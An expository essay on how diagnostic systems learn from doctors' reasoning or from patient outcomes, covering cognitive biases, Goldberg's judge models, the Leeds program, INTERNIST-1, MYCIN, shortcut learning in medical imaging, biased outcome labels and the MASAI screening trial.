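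Training can make a shared error more common. If 70% of doctors would diagnose heart failure in a patient who actually has a clot, and 30% would look for the clot, a system that learns to always give the most common answer will miss the clot every time.

For an AI that imitates doctors, then, whether other doctors make the same error matters more than whether it came from bias or missing knowledge. In an earlier study of the veterans' records, Ly found that doctors tested more for lung clots after seeing a patient who had one. A model trained on thousands of doctors should mostly average out this kind of availability bias, because the doctors have seen different recent patients. Gaps in one doctor's knowledge should also average out if most colleagues know better. But a disease in the news could affect many doctors at once, so the bias it causes may remain.

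Averaging over many doctors won't remove the bias from anchoring on the nurse's note, because every doctor who sees the patient can read the same note. The system can read it too. If it learns to predict whether doctors order a test for clots, it will learn to treat the words "heart failure" in the note as a reason not to order one.

Training on results helps only if the developer picks the right result. Clots diagnosed in the emergency department can mislead, even though they seem like a verified outcome. In Ly and colleagues' data, doctors there diagnosed clots about two-thirds less often when the note mentioned heart failure, because they had looked for them less. A system trained on those diagnoses would learn to treat a mention of heart failure as a sign that a clot is unlikely. If it were trained on clots diagnosed within 30 days instead, the mention would hardly affect its predictions.

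Specialists who grade the system's steps may anchor on the note too. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Developers could do the same for graders, and also hide the final diagnosis to limit hindsight bias.

### The same biases in language models

Language models learn from text written by doctors and many other people, so they might pick up the same biases. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten such biases. They changed a detail in each case that shouldn't affect the answer and checked whether it did. In one case, about a patient who might have a lung clot, the model always included a clot in its differential diagnosis when the opening sentence mentioned coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when that sentence mentioned chronic lung disease.

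Most of the biases appeared in the model, and they were generally larger than in earlier studies of doctors. The exception was base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test. People often make this mistake, but the model usually avoided it. Textbooks often explain the problem, so the model may have learned the correction along with the mistake. If so, a model's biases depend on what its training text covers, and developers can't assume its biases exactly match doctors'.

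In a 2025 follow-up, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier told a GPT model to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and mentioned such biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. Newer models may do better, but this resembles the result of the courses for residents, who learned to define biases without becoming better at diagnosis. A grader who rewarded the model for discussing its possible biases would have given the warned version much higher marks, even though its judgement was only slightly less biased.

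## Programs built from expert knowledge compared with programs built from patient records

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which gathered about twenty studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The clinicians weighed the information in their heads, while the formulas gave each piece of information a fixed weight based on past cases. In all but one of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

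In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 such studies, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, so clinicians often do about as well as formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* points out that the better method for a given disease also depends on how much a correct diagnosis helps and how much a false one harms. A formula that made fewer mistakes than a doctor about breathless patients could still be worse if more of its mistakes were missed clots.

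Clinicians can also notice things that a formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema but doesn't take into account that he has just broken his leg. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses research papers, Robyn Dawes, Meehl and a colleague returned to this example in 1989 and accepted that a clinician who spots a rare fact may beat the formula. But accuracy was higher overall when people followed the formula, because clinicians who could overrule it found too many exceptions.

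### A formula that copies the judge

A formula can be fitted to results only if the results are known. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked what could be done without them. He reanalysed data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients diagnosed by their hospitals as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used each patient's scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, to rate the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

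For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted that person's ratings from 11 questionnaire scores. He didn't use the patients' diagnoses to fit it. Each formula was a very simple imitation of an expert that copied the expert's answers but was not designed to reproduce the steps behind them. Goldberg then measured how well the ratings and the formulas each correlated with the hospitals' diagnoses, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect correlation.

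The lens model, which Kenneth Hammond and colleagues developed in the 1960s, breaks a judge's accuracy, rₐ, into parts:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses.
- Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings. Someone who rates the same patient differently on a tired afternoon has a lower Rₛ.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it shows how close the judge's weights come to the right ones.
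- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge sees real patterns that a linear formula misses.

The model of the judge uses the judge's weights in the same way every time. Its Rₛ is therefore 1, which removes the last term and leaves an accuracy of G × Rₑ. The model beats the judge when

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) > C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

The left side is what the judge loses by departing from their own linear formula, and the right side is what they gain from seeing patterns that the formula misses. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The left side is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.072, and the right side is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.046. The typical psychologist had some insight that the formula lacked, but lost more through inconsistency.

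| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the hospitals' diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula based on the diagnoses | 0.44 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The improvement was small, though. Copying a typical psychologist without the inconsistency closed only about a fifth of the accuracy gap between that psychologist and the formula based on diagnoses, which simply added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others.

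Most of the gap came from the weights. Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists removed much of the inconsistency but raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72, so as a group they still weighted some of the scores wrongly. Goldberg quotes a warning from a 1965 textbook that a model of several judges will reproduce any misconceptions they share.

The typical model beat the typical psychologist in five of the study's seven groups of patients, but in one group of 181 patients the psychologist scored 0.20 and the model 0.13. In another group, the typical psychologist beat the formula based on diagnoses, 0.43 to 0.39.

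Those diagnoses were the opinions of hospital staff. Goldberg marks three of the seven groups as uncontaminated, presumably because the staff had diagnosed those patients without using the questionnaire. The typical psychologist's correlations averaged 0.17 in those three groups and 0.33 in the other four. Some of the psychologists' apparent skill may therefore have been agreement with colleagues who had read the same scores. The formula's averages were much closer together, at 0.39 and 0.45.

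Goldberg recommended using models of judges only when results aren't available. When results are available, he thought people should look for new information worth including and better ways to combine it, and leave the predictions to a formula.

### The Leeds abdominal pain program

Timothy de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, divided the work in much this way. Around 1970 he and his colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain, which has a fairly short list of common causes. Hasman describes in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* how they checked whether different doctors recorded each symptom and sign the same way. They dropped the items on which doctors varied too much and defined the others precisely. Doctors then collected the findings, and the program combined them using Bayes' rule and frequencies counted from real patients' records.

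An example with only two diseases shows how the calculation works. In the Leeds trial, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no serious cause. If pain moves to the lower right side of the abdomen in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of those with non-specific pain, about 51 of the 85 and 22 of the 149 would have this symptom. A new patient from a similar group who has the symptom would therefore have a 70% chance of appendicitis. The program repeats this for each finding and for all the diseases on its list.

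The trial ran for 11 months in 1971 and included 304 patients. The program's most probable diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. The doctors had an advantage because the program used the findings from a registrar's first examination, while the senior doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain. The senior doctors recognized 75 of the cases and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients with non-specific pain.

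Surgeons confirmed most of the specific diagnoses by operating, so these diagnoses are well verified. Non-specific pain, the final diagnosis for almost half the patients, is harder to verify because it often meant only that the pain had gone away and nobody had found a cause.

### The same program with doctors' estimates

Records were expensive to collect, and many researchers hoped to do without them. In *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis*, Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues (1969) blamed the lack of usable data for computers' small effect on medical practice. They proposed asking doctors to estimate the probabilities instead.

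David Leaper, de Dombal and colleagues tested this idea in 1972 on 472 patients with abdominal pain. They ran the program twice on the same patients, first with frequencies from patients' records and then with doctors' estimates of those frequencies. It was right in about 91% of cases with the records and about 82% with the estimates. Hasman reports that the Leeds group concluded they still needed large surveys of real patients.

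This comparison of expert knowledge with records is unusually clean because the patients and the method of calculation were the same both times. It also suggests how estimates go wrong. In the appendicitis example, doctors might remember the textbook patient and guess that the pain moves in 80% of appendicitis cases and only 5% of non-specific cases. The program would then put the chance of appendicitis at 90% instead of 70%, and similar errors in other findings would multiply.

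Using the doctors' estimates, the program did about as well as the senior doctors had done in the earlier trial. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from the patient records, and little from better arithmetic alone. But doctors rarely think in percentages, and a doctor can estimate them badly and still diagnose well. The experiment measured the knowledge that doctors could state as numbers, which is also what a developer gets by interviewing them.

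### Taking the program to other hospitals

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) reported a much larger study, which compared periods before and after computers arrived at eight British centres and included 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

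A before-and-after study can't show what caused such changes, because the hospitals also gained standard forms for recording findings, some doctors received regular feedback on their performance, and several centres had a project assistant. To separate these effects, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors at four of the centres into groups. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the forms alone and to 64.8% with the forms and the computer, so more than half of the improvement came with the forms alone. Sutton (1989) concluded in a review that researchers should concentrate on the forms and the feedback, and described the computer as lacking common sense.

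The forms are a modest success for teaching the steps. They listed which questions to ask and which signs to look for, and this seems to have helped inexperienced doctors even when no program weighed the answers. That fits the finding that old examinations gave students credit for thoroughness, since thoroughness is more useful to a beginner than to an expert.

The program was less accurate outside Leeds. Adams and colleagues report that its most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases they could check. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, where it was right 48% to 59% of the time. An amended version reached 56% to 62%, and the doctors were right in 65% of cases. Hasman says problems like these probably arise because family doctors in different places refer different mixes of patients, which changes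 how common each disease is, and because doctors use the same medical terms differently from place to place.

Fresh records can help. The CLRC, a machine-learning research centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, used data on 6,387 patients in a project with an Edinburgh hospital. A simple Bayesian program chose correctly among nine diseases in 74% of cases, compared with 76% for consultants and 61% for junior doctors. That is a respectable result, but far from a lead of 12 percentage points over the senior doctors.

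### Scoring a patient with INTERNIST-1

Other developers tried to reproduce what experts know. In *Computer Aided Diagnosis* (1978), Wardle and Wardle reviewed programs based on doctors' thought processes, the physiology of disease, and statistics, and expected Bayesian statistics to give the best results. The most ambitious program built from expert knowledge was INTERNIST-1, which covered most of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a prominent physician at the University of Pittsburgh, built it with the computer scientist Harry Pople and others.

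Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a store of knowledge that took 15 person-years to build. It had profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 possible findings. The team read the literature, consulted experts and gave each finding three numbers:

- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests the disease. If the patient has the finding, the disease gains 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points.
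- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. If the patient doesn't have it, the disease loses 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points.
- Import, from 1 to 5, is how much the finding needs explaining in any patient. If the disease can't explain it, the disease loses 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 points.

The table scores an invented patient for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking. The evoking strengths and frequency come from the program's published profile of the disease, and the import is an assumption.

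| Finding | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long history of alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Tenderness in the upper right abdomen | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the urine | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Normal appetite, though most patients lose theirs | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Swollen lymph nodes, which the profile doesn't include | Import 3 | −10 |
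| **Total** | | **10** |

The total means little by itself, so the program compares it with the scores of competing diseases. Two diseases compete if one explains every finding that the other does. The program settles on the leading disease only when its score is at least 90 points higher than its nearest competitor's.

Suppose viral hepatitis is the only close competitor, and it scores −10. Alcoholic hepatitis then leads by 20 points, so the program asks questions that could separate the two diseases. It might eventually ask about a liver biopsy. A certain pattern of white blood cells would add 20 points to alcoholic hepatitis, while its absence would subtract 30, because essentially all patients with the disease have that pattern. Doctors in the Michigan State and McMaster studies tested their early hypotheses in a similar way.

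The example also contains a mistake that Miller and colleagues acknowledge. Jaundice and bilirubin in the urine are usually two signs of the same problem, but the program counts both in full. As a result, it gives too much weight to the most common explanation for a group of related findings. A simple Bayesian program has the same fault if it treats findings as independent, so building a program from patient records doesn't automatically prevent it.

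### Nineteen hard cases

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s 1969 case conferences, which belong to an earlier part of the series that Dr. CaBot learned from. The patients had 43 major diagnoses in total, most of which pathologists had confirmed.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, firm or tentative | 25 | 28 | 35 |
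| Missed diagnoses | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses proposed | 11 | 13 | 13 |

It was remarkable that a program using such simple arithmetic diagnosed these patients almost as accurately as the doctors who had treated them. But the team had reviewed 42 cases and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base, whereas the doctors might have faced diseases they didn't know. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for use with patients.

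The program's most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing findings to the wrong cause. In one case it diagnosed a patient with hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, and used this to explain her low potassium. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium. The disease profile listed causes and effects without distinguishing them. Experts had supplied the associations, but the program lacked much of the causal knowledge behind them.

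### Rules without reasons

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Under a typical rule, a bacterium that had a certain shape, stained a certain color and grew in chains was probably a streptococcus.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists each judged ten treatment plans per case without knowing their source. One plan was MYCIN's, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the others came from five Stanford specialists, two less experienced doctors and a medical student. The reviewers found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, while the Stanford specialists' scores ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

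Blinding kept the reviewers from favoring colleagues or marking down a computer. But they were still giving opinions, and nobody could check whether MYCIN's patients would have recovered. Even the best plans failed to satisfy the reviewers a third of the time, which shows how much specialists disagreed about treatment.

William Clancey, another Stanford researcher, then tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The program could already explain its advice by displaying the rules it had used, but Clancey found that this wasn't enough for teaching, as he described in a 1983 paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug permanently stains developing teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason because MYCIN could choose a drug without it. A student who knew only the rule would find it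 harder to remember and wouldn't know when to break it, for instance if a child might die without the drug.

The experts' strategy was also only implicit in the rules. Some rules checked the patient's age before asking about alcoholism, because a young child is unlikely to be an alcoholic, but the program did not state that reason. A student could see the order of the questions without learning how to choose an order for a different problem.

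MYCIN's explanations were faithful, since the rules it displayed had produced its advice, but they didn't justify that advice. A faithful explanation therefore gives a doctor only limited help in checking a system's reasoning. The missing justification also fits Schmidt and Boshuizen's theory that experts stop spelling out the causes behind their conclusions. If specialists leave out these causes when they state their knowledge, a program that copies it will contain their conclusions but not the biology that explains them.

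### Breadth against accuracy

INTERNIST-1 could consider hundreds of diseases, while the Leeds program considered seven. Hasman reports that when de Dombal's group tried to add gynecological disorders, indigestion and other problems, the program's performance fell. De Dombal concluded that such a program should cover only one area of medicine and, where possible, only one clinical problem.

Rare diseases leave few patient records. Only four of the 304 patients in the Leeds trial had diverticular disease, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel. At that rate, one hospital would need about 23 years to collect 100 cases. An expert can write a usable profile of a rare disease much faster by reading about it. Expert knowledge is therefore most valuable where records are scarce, though Leaper's experiment suggests that records are better where both exist. Large electronic databases have made records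 less scarce, and modern systems trained on results depend on these databases.

A narrow program also needs someone to decide when to use it. In the Leeds trial, eight patients had conditions that weren't on the program's list, so it couldn't have diagnosed them correctly. A doctor who wrongly assumed the breathless woman's problem was in her heart could get a precise but useless answer from a program that covered only heart diseases.

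De Dombal advised developers to make up for doctors' weaknesses instead of competing with their strengths. He thought copying human thought might be interesting research but was a poor basis for a tool doctors could use right away. The evidence supports him fairly well. Doctors are good at examining patients and noticing what doesn't fit, and the Leeds program depended on the findings they supplied. They are worse at weighing many findings consistently, which a formula does easily.

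Even so, few doctors used the Leeds program regularly. Hasman says that the desktop version took five minutes per patient, which was too long for someone seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. Doctors were also usually sure of their own answers. In a study of a program for treating fractures, residents were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. Hasman concluded that doctors would use such programs widely only if the programs were part of the system that already stores patients' records. For the breathless woman, such a program could calculate her risk of a clot as soon as a nurse enters her oxygen level, even if her doctor is sure that she has heart failure and sees no reason to ask for it.

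## What medical AI learns when it is trained only on results

The Leeds program learned from results, but doctors still chose which symptoms and signs it used. A neural network can learn directly from images without anyone choosing which features it uses, so it can find signs of disease that experts overlook.

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on X-rays, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested whether the grades were instead missing something inside the knee.

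Pierson and colleagues used X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had rated the pain in each knee on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a network to predict these scores from the images, then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays weren't used in training. On average, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap to 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of it. Adjusting instead for the network's predictions reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the predictions explained 43%.

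If a network can predict pain from a picture of a knee, some of the cause is probably in the knee. This matters for treatment because patients whose knees get worse grades from radiologists are more likely to get a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues estimated that replacing those grades with the network's scores would double the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery, from 11% to 22%. They couldn't identify what information in the images the network used that the radiologists' grades left out.

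The network had some help from experts, because during training it also had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded. Pierson and colleagues included these features to steer it toward medically meaningful patterns. Developers often have only experts' readings to train on. According to National Academies slides about the study, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays linked to patients' pain are much harder to find.

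A later experiment with knee X-rays from the same archive is a reason for caution. Dartmouth Health describes how researchers used the images to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The beer model had an AUC of 0.73, meaning it would rank a random abstainer above a random drinker 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knees don't show whether someone drinks beer, so the model must have used other information in the images that correlated with drinking habits.

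Pierson and colleagues had checked whether the pain model could have done the same. They trained it on patients from four of the archive's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. It still explained an average of 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grades. The drop from 43% may mean that the original model relied partly on site-specific cues, or just that the new versions had less training data.

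### Cues that predict the label but not the disease

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the disease. The CT order in the breathless woman's record was an invented example. Real examples appeared early in the pandemic, when several teams reported that AI could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Like the earlier teams, they took their COVID-19 images and their other images from different sources. The 408 COVID-19 images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 others came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs. The models did very well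 on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each image most affected the models' predictions. The lungs sometimes mattered, but so did the edges of the image and the small markers that distinguish the patient's left side from the right. Radiologists don't use either to look for COVID-19. The researchers then swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In the image without COVID-19, the new marker multiplied the model's predicted odds of the disease by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

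More careful data collection helps but may not be enough. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on images from one region of Spain, with and without COVID-19, and these models did badly on images from the original two sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast that a model could exploit, and found them in one assembled by computer scientists but not in three curated by medical professionals. One of those three had supplied DeGrave's Spanish COVID-19 cases, so a collection can pass a test for particular shortcuts and still lead to a model that does badly on new data when a developer combines it with images from elsewhere.

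### Shortcuts in newer models

Newer medical models still pick up on which hospital an image came from. Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on microscope images of tissue, which developers adapt to tasks such as classifying cancers. Hospitals stain and prepare tissue differently, and these differences show up in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that the hospital was easier to predict from their internal representations than the type of tissue or cancer.

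The study found that the hospital signature these models register also affected diagnoses. When a classifier built on one of the models mistook one cancer for another, it was typically because the image resembled images of the wrong cancer from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that biological features outweighed the hospital signature in only one of the ten models, and then only slightly.

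*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a larger analysis of 20 models, none of which was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to do better. Even together, standardizing the stain colors and correcting the models' internal representations for differences between hospitals didn't eliminate the drop in performance from one hospital to another. More data may eventually solve this problem, but it hadn't by 2025.

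Models trained on other types of medical image have similar problems. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 preprint, lists models that recognized a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. Such a model would do well on patients whose doctors had already found the problem and badly on those who most needed a diagnosis. The preprint also warns that a shortcut in a foundation model can spread to every system built on it. *RoentMod*, another 2026 study, reports that models can estimate age, sex and body size from a chest X-ray and use them instead of signs of disease.

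### When the recorded result is the wrong one

A model can also predict its label accurately, for sound reasons, and still do harm because the label isn't what people care about. Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

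The algorithm was meant to identify people with serious health needs, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of their care. Cost seems a reasonable proxy for need because sick people usually cost more and insurers already record it. But unequal access to care means health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In this hospital, Black patients cost 12% more on average but had 58% more active chronic illnesses. They also made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits.

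A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions wouldn't have exposed the problem. That 2025 study presents a tool for comparing possible labels before building a full model. The tool needed only 1,024 patients to compare total costs, avoidable costs and the number of chronic illnesses, but somebody still has to think of the alternative labels and have data on them.

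The fault here was in the choice of result, so it isn't an argument for imitating experts' steps. Doctors' decisions about whom to treat partly determine the cost, and a system that imitated those decisions could well learn the same inequality.

### When treatment hides the danger

A model trained on the right result can still learn something misleading if doctors have already acted to change that result. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

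Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that, in the data, they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home, but only 5% die in intensive care. If 11% of other pneumonia patients die, a model trained to predict deaths will rate asthma patients as less than half as risky as the others. A hospital that used these ratings to decide whom to admit would send asthma patients home, where their risk of death is 30%.

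Death is about as well verified as an outcome can be, so better labels wouldn't have helped. The model had correctly learned who dies under the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it. Caruana (2022) makes the same point in slides for a later talk, describing the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

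The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical method. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

Their caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up separate scores for each piece of information, such as age or temperature, and for some pairs of them, so a doctor can see each score on a graph. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also rated a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease as protective. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine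 Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based model had no rule about it.

The new model also gave a lower risk to patients who hadn't had a common blood test for kidney function. Doctors probably didn't order the test for patients who looked well, and the model had learned to use that judgement. A model trained only on results can therefore depend on experts' judgement in ways its developers didn't intend, and its predictions may change if doctors start ordering tests differently.

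### How people found these failures

Developers usually check a medical model by testing it at another hospital. That would catch some of these failures and miss others.

| Failure | What exposed it | Would testing at another hospital expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Markers on COVID-19 X-rays | A drop in performance at new hospitals, then swapping the markers | Yes, unless the same cue works there too |
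| Cost in place of illness | Comparing the scores with patients' illnesses | Not if the test also measures cost |
| Asthma and pneumonia | A readable rule that made no medical sense | Not if doctors there also give asthma patients intensive care |

Outside testing is still essential. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A test on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors hadn't noticed how badly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

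DeGrave and colleagues warn that a model can pass a test on X-rays from another hospital by using a shortcut. For example, if men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the other hospital, a model that recognizes a patient's sex from the X-ray will gain some accuracy at both without detecting signs of the disease.

Inspecting a model can help reveal whether it relies on shortcuts, though inspection also has limits. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, hid different parts of medical images to see which ones the models needed. It found strong evidence that models used irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. With photographs of the eye, the accuracy of models for detecting glaucoma gave no sign of a shortcut. The researchers point out that such a model could still be using the wrong feature within the correct part of the eye.

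In each case, checking the model also required knowing how an expert would reach the result, even though nobody had trained the model to follow that process. DeGrave and colleagues could identify the markers as a shortcut because they knew what radiologists look for. The asthma rule looked wrong to people who knew what asthma does to the lungs.

Experts may also reject real discoveries. A radiologist who allowed only familiar features would have thrown out whatever the knee model had found. An unfamiliar pattern should instead prompt a search for other explanations. Intensive care readily explains why asthma seemed protective. But when Pierson and colleagues tested alternatives such as site, body weight and race for the knee model, it still predicted pain after they adjusted for each one.

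### Judging an opaque system by what happens to patients

A hospital can find out whether patients do better when doctors use a model, even if nobody can fully explain the model's reasoning. The largest such trial in cancer screening, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

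The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that they tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, and that their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works. They are also a good check on an AI system because doctors diagnose them later, regardless of how the program or the radiologists classified the original image.

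Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

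The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the trial's results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the program caused a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it that way. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test. This is still a very good result, because an earlier analysis found that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

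The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have harmed the patient. Results from later screening rounds should help show how many cancers fall into each group.

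MASAI is much better evidence of benefit than the before-and-after study of the Leeds program, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for a difference between the groups. The trial tested a program working with radiologists, at least one of whom read every mammogram. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, so the pathology results are a reason to keep monitoring the program when other hospitals adopt it. The researchers didn't collect information on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't have detected a disparity like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found.

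A trial can reveal a failure that nobody thought to look for, but only after it has affected patients. A trial of the 1990s pneumonia networks might have found that patients with asthma died when hospitals sent them home. Because the researchers could read the rule, they saw the danger before any patient was at risk.

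## Experiments that train or prompt language models on reasoning steps

Because language models write out their reasoning, researchers can train one copy of a model on steps and another on results, then compare the two. The first experiments were in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Experiments in medicine followed, but few have equally good controls.

### Scoring a four-step solution

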